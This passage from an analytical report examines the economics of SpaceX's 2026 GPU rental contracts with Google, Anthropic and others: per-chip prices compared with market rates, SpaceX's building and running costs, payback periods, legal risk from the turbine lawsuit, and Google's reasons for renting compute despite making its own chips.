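The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but the ruling removes the company's most natural defense. xAI has asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to pause the case. In that request, it said the US military relies on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

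Two other legal challenges matter at least as much for SpaceX's customers. In May the NAACP asked for an emergency injunction to shut the turbines down, and the court was due to hear the request in late August. No shutdown order has come to light. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP in the lawsuit, also appealed in April against the permit for the permanent plant. If that appeal succeeded, SpaceX would have to retire the temporary turbines by July 2027 without an approved replacement.

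### What this means for delivery to customers

SpaceX could probably afford a fine. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one continuing violation, the fine would be about $3.4 million a day, while Google alone pays $30 million a day at the full rate. The court could count differently, and penalties would also start from the day each turbine began running, but the fines would still be small compared with the rent.

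An injunction would be much worse. xAI told the court in May that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. Losing 495 megawatts from the May fleet would have left about 800 megawatts for a site that needed about 1,135 by mid-June, a shortfall larger than the entire consumption of a 110,000-GPU cluster like Google's. The turbines SpaceX added over the summer would have narrowed that gap, but the NAACP's argument applies to any turbine on a trailer, so a court that accepted it for 27 turbines might well apply it to the rest.

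SpaceX disclosed this danger in its IPO filing, warning investors that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. A judge might hesitate to cut off a site that the government says matters to national security, and could instead order pollution controls or a faster phase-out. Either would cost SpaceX money and might reduce its capacity, but would be far less disruptive than a sudden shutdown.

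This risk varies by customer. Anthropic's chips at Colossus I can run largely on grid power. Reflection's chips and those xAI uses to train Grok 5 depend on the Southaven turbines, as do Google's if they are at Colossus II. In a power shortage, SpaceX would have a strong financial reason to switch off its own chips first, because it would lose no rent, but that would delay Grok 5, which it is counting on to catch up with its tenants.

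SpaceX is attractive as a supplier because it can add computing quickly, largely by reusing existing buildings and generating its own power instead of waiting for a utility. It added the second cluster at Colossus II in 64 days, so it could realistically meet the September 30 deadline in a building that was already prepared. Relying on its own power is also a risk, because keeping the cluster running until June 2029 will require turbines with valid permits or a grid connection, and getting either takes longer than 64 days.

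## The price per chip and what a chip costs SpaceX

Google pays SpaceX about $11.46 an hour for each GPU, more than almost any published 2026 rental price for comparable chips. At that price, SpaceX should recover the cluster's cost after 8 to 13 months of full fees. SpaceX's finance chief claims that new computing pays for itself in under a year, which is plausible for this contract, but Google has committed to only six months of full fees.

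### What each customer pays per chip

A monthly fee of $920 million for 110,000 GPUs comes to $8,364 per GPU, or $11.46 an hour in an average month of 730 hours. If Google keeps the chips busy 80% of the time, it pays $14.32 for each hour of use.

Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, but its price per chip depends on which chip count is right.

| Customer | GPUs | $ per GPU per month | $ per GPU-hour |
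|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 110,000 | 8,364 | 11.46 |
| Anthropic, Colossus I only | 220,000 | 5,682 | 7.78 |
| Anthropic, both sites | 325,000 | 3,846 | 5.27 |

Anthropic probably pays the lowest of these prices, because its fee also covers chips at Colossus II. Both capefearadvisors and Quiroz-Gutierrez give a count of 325,000 chips. *Inside Alphabet's Massive $920 Million Monthly AI Deal With SpaceX*, by Barron's reporter Root, uses the same count and arrives at about $3,800 per chip a month, although it misstates Anthropic's fee as $1.5 billion. On this count, Google pays a little over twice as much per chip as Anthropic.

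The prices per chip in SpaceX's later contracts are unknown because the chip counts are unknown. Reflection's fee would rent about 18,000 GPUs at Google's price, or about 30,000 at $6.75 per GPU per hour, a typical rate for a one-year contract in July 2026. The six-month contracts SpaceX signed in July would cover about 130,000 GPUs at Google's price, or about 230,000 at the lower rate. If SpaceX's terms are still improving, as it says, the smaller GPU counts are more likely.

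### Market prices for similar chips

Most large GPU rentals are private contracts, so outsiders rely on surveys and posted prices, often from companies with a commercial interest in the market. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, give contract rates for the GB300. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research company that also advises lenders and arranges some rentals. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives a one-year rate for the older H100. Akash Network (2026), a computing marketplace, reports median on-demand prices, which are for chips rented by the hour with no commitment. Spheron (2026), which rents out GPUs, quotes CoreWeave's list price, and the venture capitalist Tunguz cites an index of B200 prices.

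The B200 and B300 are the same generation of chip as the GB200 and GB300 but come in ordinary servers instead of racks of 72.

| Chip | Kind of price | Date, 2026 | $ per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contract | March | 2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | On demand | August | 3.38 | Akash Network |
| B200 | Index | Late April | 4.95 | Tunguz |
| B200 | On demand | August | 6.22 | Akash Network |
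| B300 | On demand | August | 7.98 | Akash Network |
| GB200 | CoreWeave list price | August | 10.50 | Spheron |
| GB300 | Six-year contract | July | About 4.00 | Nishball and colleagues |
| GB300 | One-year contract | July | 6.75 | Nishball and colleagues |

If Google has GB300s, it pays 70% more than a customer on a one-year contract and nearly three times as much as one on a six-year contract. If it has GB200s, it pays 9% more than CoreWeave's list price, though large customers often don't pay list price.

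*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports a lower median posted price of $5.45 for the newest chips in November, but its group includes much cheaper hardware, such as the RTX 5090, a gaming card. The only higher price on record is the $14 an hour that customers were competing to pay for B200s at Amazon in the spring, according to SemiAnalysis. That price was for spare capacity, so it is a poor guide to the cost of 110,000 chips.

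If Google's chips need about 220 megawatts of electrical power, Google pays about $50 million per megawatt a year. Microsoft receives about $14 million per megawatt from OpenAI, according to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026). An earlier SemiAnalysis article, *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026), says Google pays about four times what SpaceX's peers charge per megawatt, and Anthropic pays about three times.

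### Why Google pays so much

Google pays more per chip than Anthropic partly because its chips are newer. Most of Anthropic's are H100s and H200s, which rent for much less. At Akash Network's August on-demand prices, including $4.47 an hour for the H200, Anthropic's likely mix would cost about $5.15 per chip-hour, almost exactly what it pays. Google's chips would cost $7.98, or 55% more. Both estimates assume that GB300s cost as much as B300s, and the estimate for Anthropic also assumes that its chips at Colossus II are GB300s. Google pays 117% more than Anthropic, so the type of chip accounts for only about half of the gap.

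The short commitment explains much of the difference between Google's price and the long-term market price. A provider that lets a customer leave early takes the risk that prices will have fallen by then. A GB300 rents for $4.00 an hour on a six-year contract and $6.75 on a one-year contract. A B300 rented on demand costs $7.98 an hour, about halfway between the six-year GB300 price and what Google pays.

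The remaining $3.48 is harder to explain by flexibility. Google has committed to six months, which is longer than an on-demand customer commits. SpaceX can also end the contract from 2027, which makes the capacity less dependable and should, if anything, lower the price. Anthropic's contract was even easier to leave from the start, yet it costs less than half as much per chip.

Google's fee also covers CPUs, memory and other components, but so do most market prices. To explain the remaining $3.48 an hour, extra equipment would have to be worth about $3.4 billion a year, more than a third of what the entire cluster probably cost to build. Google may be getting additional storage or processors, but it is unlikely to be getting that much.

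Scarcity best explains the rest. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year rental price of an H100 rose by almost 40%, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. The B200 index more than doubled between early March and late April, from $2.31 to $4.95. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Google signed in June and wanted its chips by the end of September.

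Google also wanted the chips in one block. The largest ordinary contracts usually run for four or five years and cover clusters of 50 to 100 megawatts or more, which hold roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s. Neoclouds can't easily offer such clusters for a few months, because their lenders won't finance the chips without a long contract with a financially strong customer. SpaceX could build without such a contract. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had never seen a rental so large and so short, and argue that it created a new kind of market.

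With so few sellers, SpaceX could charge according to what the computing was worth to Google rather than what it cost to provide. In their August article, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn over $100 million a year per megawatt by selling access to their models on GB300s, about twice what Google pays in rent. They simulated serving the most advanced models at full list prices, so Google may earn less from Gemini Enterprise. But if its revenue is close to that level, Google is better off paying $11.46 an hour than turning customers away.

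### What it costs to install a chip

The chips are the largest cost, but estimates of their price vary. According to Spheron, analysts put a rack of 72 GB200s at about $3.9 million, or $54,000 per GPU. Morgan Stanley estimates that a GB300 rack costs $3.99 million, or $55,000 per GPU, while other estimates go as high as $6.5 million, or $90,000 per GPU.

SpaceX also has to pay for the building, cooling and power supply. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that a draft of the prospectus gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus II. At two kilowatts per GPU, that is $5,400 per GPU, a tenth of the price of the hardware, so it can't include the chips. Morningstar treated it as the full cost of the infrastructure and wrongly concluded that Anthropic's rent would repay it in under a month. The figure is more believable as the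 cost of the building and its equipment. Adding it to the price of a GB300 gives about $61,000 per GPU, or $6.7 billion for Google's order. This is a low estimate, since it probably leaves out the network between the racks.

SpaceX's spending suggests a higher cost. The company spent about $15.8 billion on AI computing in the second quarter of 2026 and added 0.4 gigawatts, or $39.5 million per megawatt. That is $79,000 per GPU, or $8.7 billion for Google's order. These estimates are rough because SpaceX pays for some equipment before it is running and may have paid for some of the new chips in earlier quarters.

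capefearadvisors calculates a much lower cost, roughly $20 billion for about a gigawatt, from AI capital spending between January 2025 and March 2026. That would be $40,000 per GPU, less than the price of the racks. The calculation leaves out 2024, when xAI built the first cluster at Colossus I.

For SpaceX's expansion in 2027, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume $50 million per megawatt, which would be $100,000 per GPU and $11 billion for a cluster like Google's. This is probably too high for Google's chips, because SpaceX plans to build its new clusters with Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Vera Rubin rack costs $7.8 million, almost twice as much as a GB300 rack.

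### What it costs to own and run

SpaceX doesn't publish a cost per chip for power or staff, but under rough assumptions both are small compared with the rent. A GPU needs about 2.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 24 cents an hour, and doubling the electricity price would add another 24 cents. If 1,000 people looked after the cluster at a cost of $300,000 each a year, they would add 31 cents per GPU-hour. An allowance of 45 cents for repairs, insurance and everything else brings the total to $1.00 an hour, or about $960 million a year for 110,000 GPUs.

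Financing is cheaper for SpaceX than for most neoclouds. The $25 billion of bonds it issued after its share offering carry an average interest rate of 5.855%, whereas CoreWeave's unsecured five-year bonds yield about 10%. At a cost of $79,000 per GPU, first-year interest is 53 cents an hour at SpaceX's rate and would be 90 cents at CoreWeave's. SpaceX also uses money from shareholders, who receive no interest but expect a higher return than bondholders.

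How long the chips remain useful matters more. $79,000 comes to $1.50 an hour over six years, a period many providers use, and $2.25 over four. In late 2025, analysts criticized the six-year assumption because they expected new chips to make old ones nearly worthless. The shortage has since weakened that argument. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts, some through 2028, at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. But those renewals happened in a very tight market, and they don't show what a GB300 will earn in 2031.

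| Cost | $ per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Wear and aging of the equipment, over six years | 1.50 |
| Interest in the first year | 0.53 |
| Power | 0.24 |
| Staff, repairs and other costs | 0.76 |
| Total | 3.03 |
| Google's fee | 11.46 |

Google therefore pays nearly four times what the chips probably cost SpaceX, or about three times if they last only four years. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives a lower cost of $1.86 an hour for a very large owner of GB200s, including the cost of capital. If SpaceX's cost were that low, Google would be paying about six times as much as SpaceX does.

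### Does new computing pay for itself in a year?

On SpaceX's August results call, finance chief Bret Johnsen said that the "current economics have translated into a less than one year payback" on new computing. Payback is the time it takes for rent, after running costs, to cover what SpaceX spent on the cluster. Google's full fee is $11.04 billion a year, or about $10.1 billion after running costs. At that rate, SpaceX would recover the cost of a $6.7 billion cluster in 8 months, an $8.7 billion cluster in just over 10, and an $11 billion cluster in 13.

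Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect rent of $30 million to $50 million a year per megawatt on a cost of $50 million. They also say that SpaceX recovers its investment in less than a year, but those figures give a payback of 12 to 20 months, even before running costs. Musk's guess for Vera Rubin chips is the same range, $30 to $50 per watt, and Google's contract is at the very top of it.

Johnsen's claim holds for a contract as good as Google's, provided SpaceX builds about as cheaply as its second-quarter spending suggests. It also depends on when the 10 months start. SpaceX pays for much of the equipment before a customer begins using it, and Google paid a reduced fee until October, so SpaceX needs more than 10 months to recover the money from the time it spends it.

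Payback also depends on how much of the new computing SpaceX rents out. If it kept a tenth of an $8.7 billion cluster for training Grok, the share Musk expects, and rented out the rest at Google's price, payback would take nearly 12 months. It would take longer if SpaceX also used some of the cluster to run Grok for customers who paid less than Google does.

The July contracts, which Johnsen gave as an example, last only six months. SpaceX would have to renew them or find other tenants at similar prices to recover its investment within the year.

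The third-quarter results are consistent with what Johnsen said but can't confirm it. Gerut reported AI revenue of $7.6 billion, up $5 billion from the second quarter. Over a year, an increase of that size would bring in $20 billion, more than the $15.8 billion SpaceX had spent on AI computing in the second quarter. But the increase also includes revenue from Cursor, which SpaceX bought, and rent from Anthropic for chips that were already in place.

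### If Google leaves after six months

If Google gives notice at the first opportunity, SpaceX will have earned about $5 billion after running costs from six months of full fees by the end of March 2027. It would still have to recover $3.7 billion of the cost of an $8.7 billion cluster, not counting whatever Google paid during the ramp-up. How soon it recovers the rest depends mostly on what the next tenant pays.

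The July 2026 prices for a GB300 give two possible rates, $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and $4.00 on a six-year contract. Nvidia's minimum-rent guarantees to neoclouds give a more pessimistic one. Nishball and colleagues put the low end of those guarantees at an average of $2.36 an hour over six years. SpaceX isn't known to have such a guarantee, but the figure is a reasonable guess at what the chips might earn in a weak market.

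The table shows how many months, counting from October 2026, SpaceX would take to recover its investment, assuming a new tenant moves in as soon as Google leaves.

| Rent from April 2027, $ per GPU-hour | $6.7 billion cluster | $8.7 billion cluster | $11 billion cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.46 (Google stays) | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| 6.75 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| 4.00 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| 2.36 | 21 | 39 | 61 |

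Only the cheapest cluster would then pay for itself in under a year, and only at $6.75 an hour. Even so, SpaceX would be unlikely to lose money on Google's cluster. At $4.00 an hour, the rent would cover the estimated $3.03 hourly cost of owning and running a chip. At $2.36 it wouldn't, but Google's six months of high fees would already have paid for more than half of an $8.7 billion cluster.

Google would have paid $24.84 billion between April 2027 and June 2029. Over the same 27 months, a replacement tenant would bring in $14.6 billion at $6.75 per chip per hour, or $8.7 billion at $4.00. SpaceX would lose more income during any gap between tenants, although 90 days' notice gives it some time to find a replacement.

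Google is also most likely to leave when computing has become cheaper elsewhere, so the July 2026 prices would be too optimistic. If it leaves because its own data centers are ready, computing could still be scarce. Higher server prices may support rents for a while. Akash Network cites a report by The Information that Nvidia systems shipped from early 2027 will cost around 17% more, which would make chips already installed more valuable.

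A fall in rents would hurt SpaceX more on the clusters it builds next, which will cost more and won't have earned six months of Google's fees. If SpaceX had to rent them out at the $14 million per megawatt a year that Microsoft gets from OpenAI, a cluster costing $50 million per megawatt would take more than three and a half years to recover its cost, before running costs.

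## Why Google rents computing although it makes its own chips

Google rents chips from SpaceX because its cloud customers want more computing than it can install in 2026. Designing its own chips doesn't solve this, since other companies have to make them and Google still needs buildings and power to run them. The shortage is well documented and began before the deal. Google's claim that the rental is short-term is harder to support, because its orders were still growing in the autumn.

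A shortage at Google is surprising. The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* notes that, by some estimates, the company is the world's largest single owner of AI computing.

### Google's stated reason

A Google spokesperson called the rental "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise and "a short-term, timely agreement", and said that demand had been "even higher than we expected" (The Straits Times, *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google*, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars).

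Companies use the Gemini Enterprise platform to build and run AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using the company's own data. Agents need a lot of inference because they may run the model dozens of times to finish one task, while a chatbot may answer a question with one run.

The product has grown quickly. Google introduced it in October 2025, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*. Four months later it had sold more than eight million paid seats, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*. The number of paying monthly users rose 40% in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, were using it by July.

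None of these figures measures how much computing Gemini Enterprise uses. A company counts as a user whether it has given the product to 50 employees or 50,000. Google hasn't said how many chips the product needs, so outsiders can't check whether it could keep 110,000 GPUs busy by itself.

In July Pichai explained the use of outside capacity to analysts somewhat differently. According to the transcript in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, he said Google was trying to support "very, very large customers" of its cloud business. Serving them might be very costly for a few months, he said, but would pay off over contracts lasting years. He asked whether one should be willing to take an "upfront six-month deal" to win such a customer.

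This could be the same as June's explanation, since very large companies buy Gemini Enterprise. It would also fit an AI lab that rents Google's chips to run its own models. The difference matters little in practice, because running Gemini on a GPU at SpaceX can free one in Google's own data centers for someone else.

Pichai's phrase "six-month deal" matches the six months of full fees that Google has committed to pay. It suggests that Google's managers thought the rental was worth the money even if it lasted only that long. But Pichai may have been speaking loosely, and the phrase doesn't show that Google plans to leave in the spring.

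### How short of computing Google is

Google reported the shortage five weeks before it signed with SpaceX, so it didn't invent the shortage to explain an awkward contract with a competitor. On April 29, Pichai told analysts on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was "compute constrained in the near term" and that its cloud revenue "would have been higher" if it could have met demand.

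The table tracks Google's cloud business and Alphabet's spending through 2026, in billions of dollars except the percentages. The third-quarter figures come from *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) and *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), an article about Alphabet's quarterly filing. Backlog is contracted revenue that Google has not yet earned. Free cash flow is the cash the business generates minus its capital spending.

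| 2026 | Cloud revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Cloud operating margin | Backlog | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 20.0 | 63% | 32.9% | 462 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Second quarter | 24.8 | 82% | 35.6% | 514 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Third quarter | 30.7 | 103% | 36.2% | 568 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

The third-quarter backlog is for all of Alphabet, so it may include a little that isn't cloud business.

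Google doubled its cloud revenue in a year, so it must have had some spare computing. It was adding capacity quickly, but not as quickly as customers wanted it. In the second quarter, existing customers exceeded their commitments by more than 50%, up from 45% in the first. This growth is hard to plan for because it doesn't appear in the backlog.

In July Google expected to turn just over half of its $514 billion backlog into revenue within 24 months. That averages about $32 billion a quarter, more than the entire cloud business earned in the third quarter, before counting any new contract. Some of the backlog is for hardware that customers will install in their own data centers, so it won't need space in Google's. The October backlog figure also includes $16.8 billion that Crux AI, a joint venture partly owned by Google, has agreed to pay.

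How Google divides its computing also affects who doesn't get enough. Pichai has twice described the order of priority. Google first sets aside what it needs to develop its most advanced models, then supplies Search, YouTube and the cloud business. Within the cloud business, it favors customers who use Google's own models. By July, Google had started training Gemini 4, which Pichai called its most ambitious run yet.

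Cloud customers' shortage of computing was therefore partly Google's choice. Google could have served more of them by training Gemini 4 on fewer chips, but it would have risked falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Renting from SpaceX meant it did not have to choose between the two.

### What Google is spending

Google has been trying to meet its need for computing by building more capacity. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in October 2025 Alphabet raised its forecast of capital spending for that year to $91–93 billion, from $75–85 billion. Alphabet's first forecast for 2026 was about twice as high, and it has since raised that forecast.

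| When Alphabet gave the forecast | Capital spending in 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|
| With its results for the fourth quarter of 2025 | 175–185 |
| April 2026 | 180–190 |
| July 2026 | 195–205 |
| October 2026 | About 200 |

Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026. To reach $200 billion for the year, it would need to spend about $68 billion in the fourth quarter, a third more than in the previous quarter. It expects to spend about $300 billion in 2027.

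Alphabet's business no longer produces enough cash to cover its spending on computing. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June 2026, including $10 billion worth to Berkshire Hathaway, and its long-term debt had grown from about $16 billion to about $100 billion in a year. Investors provided the money without much difficulty, but Google still did not have enough finished computing capacity that summer.

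### Why money does not produce capacity at once

Google designs its TPUs, but TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. TSMC uses the same kind of advanced production lines for Nvidia's GPUs, so the two companies compete for capacity. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps and roughly three months or more. TSMC can't add much capacity on short notice, because a new factory takes years to build.

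The finished processor must then go to a packaging plant, which mounts it beside stacks of memory on a thin base that carries thousands of connections between them. Without those connections, the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Few plants can do this work at the necessary scale, and Nvidia has reserved much of their capacity.

Memory is a separate bottleneck. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs both need it, so Google can't avoid a memory shortage by using its own chips.

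Google needs data centers to house the chips it makes. A data center needs land, permits, a building, cooling equipment and a network. It also needs transformers and a grid connection, which a utility may take several years to provide. Builders who would rather generate their own power have to wait for turbines.

SpaceX cites a two-year benchmark for building a 100-megawatt site, which is less than half of the 220 megawatts that Google's chips at SpaceX probably need. Even at that pace, a site large enough for those chips, begun on the day Google signed, would not open until June 2028, with only a year of the SpaceX contract left. SpaceX has an interest in making construction sound slow, and Google doesn't have to wait two years for its next building because it already has many sites under way. But it had plans for those sites before demand for Gemini Enterprise exceeded its expectations.

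A data center's building, chips and power have to arrive at about the same time, because the building earns nothing without chips, and chips lose value while they wait for power. Google had this problem in the first quarter of 2026. It was saying that it couldn't meet demand, but S&P Global (2026) reported in May that its capital spending for the quarter was slightly below analysts' expectations, mainly because of the timing of TPU and GPU deployments and of construction milestones.

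Google has also contracted for a lot of capacity that it cannot use yet. At the end of September, Alphabet had signed $130.5 billion of data-center and energy leases that had not yet started, according to Rijo. It had also committed to $924.4 billion of purchases, including chips, servers and electricity, though that sum also covers video rights. In March it completed its purchase of Intersect, which develops power and data-center sites, and in April it raised its spending forecast because of that purchase.

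Making its own chips gives Google cheaper processors, without Nvidia's profit margin. But it does very little to get computing capacity running sooner, which is what Google wanted from SpaceX.

### Why it rents Nvidia chips

If Google wanted a large outside cluster, it almost had to rent Nvidia's chips. SpaceX has hundreds of thousands of them. Because TPUs are Google's own chips, nobody else had a comparable number to rent to it.

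Google can run its own models on Nvidia's chips. Pichai said in July that Google runs these models for cloud customers on both TPUs and GPUs, naming Gemini Enterprise as an example. Google already had the software to run its models on rented GPUs, although engineers would still have to set it up and test it on SpaceX's machines.

Google also has many cloud customers who want GPUs. Developers have used CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, to write AI software for its chips since the 2000s. Suppose a bank has trained a fraud-detection model on GPUs, and its engineers wrote some of the routines in CUDA to make it faster. Those routines won't run on a TPU, so to switch, the bank would have to replace them, check that the model still gives the same answers and tune it again for speed. The switch might save money in the end, but it would take the bank's engineers months.

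Google is trying to make it easier to move between GPUs and TPUs. Its TPUs support PyTorch, the programming framework in which most researchers write their models, and vLLM and SGLang, two programs that companies use to run finished models. Customers whose software relies only on these tools can switch with much less work. Alphabet still calls Nvidia's GPUs "a core part" of what it offers, and in the spring Pichai described "massive interest" in them.

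Google can therefore use the SpaceX chips to run Gemini or to serve customers who depend on CUDA, renting them either the SpaceX chips or its own GPUs that those chips free up. A block of outside TPUs, if one had existed, would have been less useful for serving those customers.

### How TPU sales use the same supply

Google rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX while supplying its own chips, TPUs, to other companies, including some competitors. Customers such as the AI lab Thinking Machines, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the robot maker Boston Dynamics rent TPUs in Google's data centers. In the second quarter of 2026, Google also began delivering complete TPU systems to customers' own data centers.

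The largest known commitment is to Anthropic, which announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. According to The Information, Meta was in talks the following month to rent TPUs in 2026 and put them in its own data centers from 2027.

A gigawatt is more than four times what the chips Google is renting from SpaceX probably need. In that sense, Google could have avoided the rental by promising Anthropic less, but it would have given up long-term revenue to avoid a deal it can leave after six months. TPU orders on this scale also help pay for the next chip design, and Pichai told analysts that outside sales bring economies of scale.

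How much computing Google gives up with each TPU it sells depends on which resource is scarcest. If Google is short of processors, packaging or memory, every TPU it sells is one fewer for Gemini. If it is short of buildings and power, selling a TPU for a customer's data center takes almost nothing from Gemini, because Google had nowhere to plug that chip in. Pichai's remarks in July suggest that buildings and power are scarcer. He said Google was increasingly looking for chances to put TPUs in data centers belonging to customers or other companies, such as in a project with the investment firm Blackstone, to balance outside demand against its own.

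The SpaceX deal is also consistent with a shortage of buildings and power, because SpaceX provides both along with the chips. But SpaceX's order of Nvidia chips also gave Google the use of processors and memory it didn't have to find itself, so the deal doesn't show which shortage is worse.

Sales of complete TPU systems can't explain much of the shortage in mid-2026, because Google expected only a relatively small part of the revenue in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. But Google had already begun stockpiling systems to sell, which used chips and memory before it recorded the revenue. Deliveries of these systems will compete more with Google's own needs in 2027, when it can also leave the SpaceX agreement.

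### Renting compared with building

Although the rent is large for SpaceX, it is fairly small for Google. At the full rate, Google pays $11 billion a year, which is about 5.5% of Alphabet's capital spending in 2026 and less than 4% of what it plans for 2027.

The computing is small by Google's standards too. If Google built at the $39.5 million per megawatt implied by SpaceX's spending, $200 billion a year would pay for about 5 gigawatts a year, and a 220-megawatt cluster would be about 16 days' worth of construction. This estimate is rough, because TPUs cost less than GPUs and some of the money pays for buildings that will open later. But it shows why a modest delay could leave Google looking for a cluster of this size.

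Renting is poor value for money. The table compares the full fee with the cost of owning the same chips, assuming Google's costs would be similar to SpaceX's estimated $3.03 per GPU-hour.

| Period from October 2026 | Rent, $ billion | Cost of owning, $ billion | Extra cost of renting, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 12 months | 11.0 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| 33 months | 30.4 | 8.0 | 22.3 |

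The estimate spreads the cost of the chips over six years, and an owner who needed them for only six months would have to find another use for them afterwards. That isn't a serious worry for Google, which could move the chips to other work.

However, Google couldn't own these chips in October 2026, so its alternative to renting was to turn customers away. Over six months, the rental makes sense if those customers are worth at least $4.1 billion more to Google than it would cost to serve them on its own chips. At the cloud business's recent margin of 36%, about $11 billion of revenue would produce that much profit, which is only 2% of Alphabet's backlog. A few customers who stay for several years could bring in that revenue, as Pichai argues.

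The argument for renting gets weaker the longer the rental lasts. Paying $4.1 billion extra to keep customers until Google's own buildings are ready is easy to defend, but an extra $22.3 billion would mean Google had failed for almost three years to add capacity it normally builds in weeks.

In July Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, told investors that the company would use more outside capacity in the third quarter as a "bridging strategy", which would put modest pressure on profit margins. S&P Global's July summary (2026) describes the pressure as temporary and partly due to the cost of integrating Wiz, a security company that Google bought.

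No such damage was visible in the third quarter. The cloud business's operating profit rose to $11.12 billion from $3.59 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and its margin rose to 36%. But SpaceX charged a reduced fee until October, so the fourth quarter will be the first to show the effect of the full fee, which comes to $2.76 billion over three months. If customers paid Google that much for using the chips, and nothing else changed from the third quarter, the margin would fall to 33%. If the chips stood idle, it would fall to 27%.

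### Other explanations for the deal

The least flattering explanation is that Google planned badly. It repeatedly raised its spending forecasts, and its spokesperson said that demand had exceeded expectations. It also sold a lot of TPU capacity to others, then had to rent from a competitor at a very high price.

But to have another 220 megawatts ready in October 2026, Google would have had to choose a site in about autumn 2024, going by SpaceX's two-year benchmark. That was a year before it launched Gemini Enterprise. It could have built spare capacity, at a cost of perhaps $2.9 billion a year for a cluster of this size. Like most of its competitors, Google underestimated demand, and it is paying for the mistake.

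Google may also want to keep the chips from competitors, though this deal would be a weak way to do it. Computing is scarce, so any GPU Google rents is unavailable to OpenAI or Anthropic, whatever Google intended. But Google took only about a sixth of SpaceX's GPUs, and a month later SpaceX still had enough to sign $6.7 billion of contracts with other customers. SpaceX can also end the agreement from 2027 and rent the chips to anyone. And Google probably wouldn't supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs if it wanted to leave the company short of computing.

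Google's stake in SpaceX is a more plausible reason for the deal. Google owned roughly 5% of the company when it signed the contract, a week before the shares began trading. That stake recovers only about five cents of each dollar Google pays in rent, but the contract could also have raised SpaceX's value. SpaceX was aiming for a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. An increase of $81 billion, or less than 5%, would have made Google's shares worth $4.1 billion more, which equals the extra cost of renting for six months. A contract promising $11 billion a year to a company with $18.7 billion in revenue could plausibly have had that effect.

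The gain would only be on paper until Google sold its shares, and it could easily disappear. Alphabet reported an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter, which the independent analyst Luke Lango attributes to SpaceX, according to Gerut.

Google has another reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX. In May the two companies were discussing launching test equipment for Project Suncatcher, Google's planned data centers in orbit, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times. Google was also looking at other launch companies.

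The shareholding may have made Google more willing to pay a high price or to sign before the listing, but no public document or statement shows that it did. Google was short of computing before the share offering and kept seeking outside capacity afterwards, so the shortage alone is enough to explain why it made the deal, and the shareholding explains at most the deal's timing and part of its price.

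### Whether the bridge is ending

Google has named no other supplier on the scale of SpaceX since June, although Ashkenazi's plan for the third quarter may have included smaller ones. It also uses other companies' buildings without renting their chips. By the end of September, Alphabet had given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. A guarantee makes it easier for a builder to borrow, and Google pays only if the tenant doesn't.

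Google's own capacity is growing. Its capital spending in the third quarter was more than double the $24 billion it spent a year earlier. In July, Alphabet said it had raised its spending forecast for 2026 mainly because it was delivering capacity sooner. Google's newest TPU for inference does 80% more work per dollar than the previous generation. By the spring of 2027, Google may well be able to move the work it runs at SpaceX into its own data centers.

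Google may not want to leave the agreement early if customers take up the capacity in those buildings first. The backlog grew by roughly $54 billion in the third quarter, about as much as in the second, even though Google was earning revenue from it faster than before. Deliveries of TPU systems will speed up in 2027, and Gemini 4 will need computing once Google offers it to customers. Musk's claim in late November that Google wants more computing from SpaceX fits Alphabet's figures better than an early exit does.

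## What Anthropic and other customers rent from SpaceX

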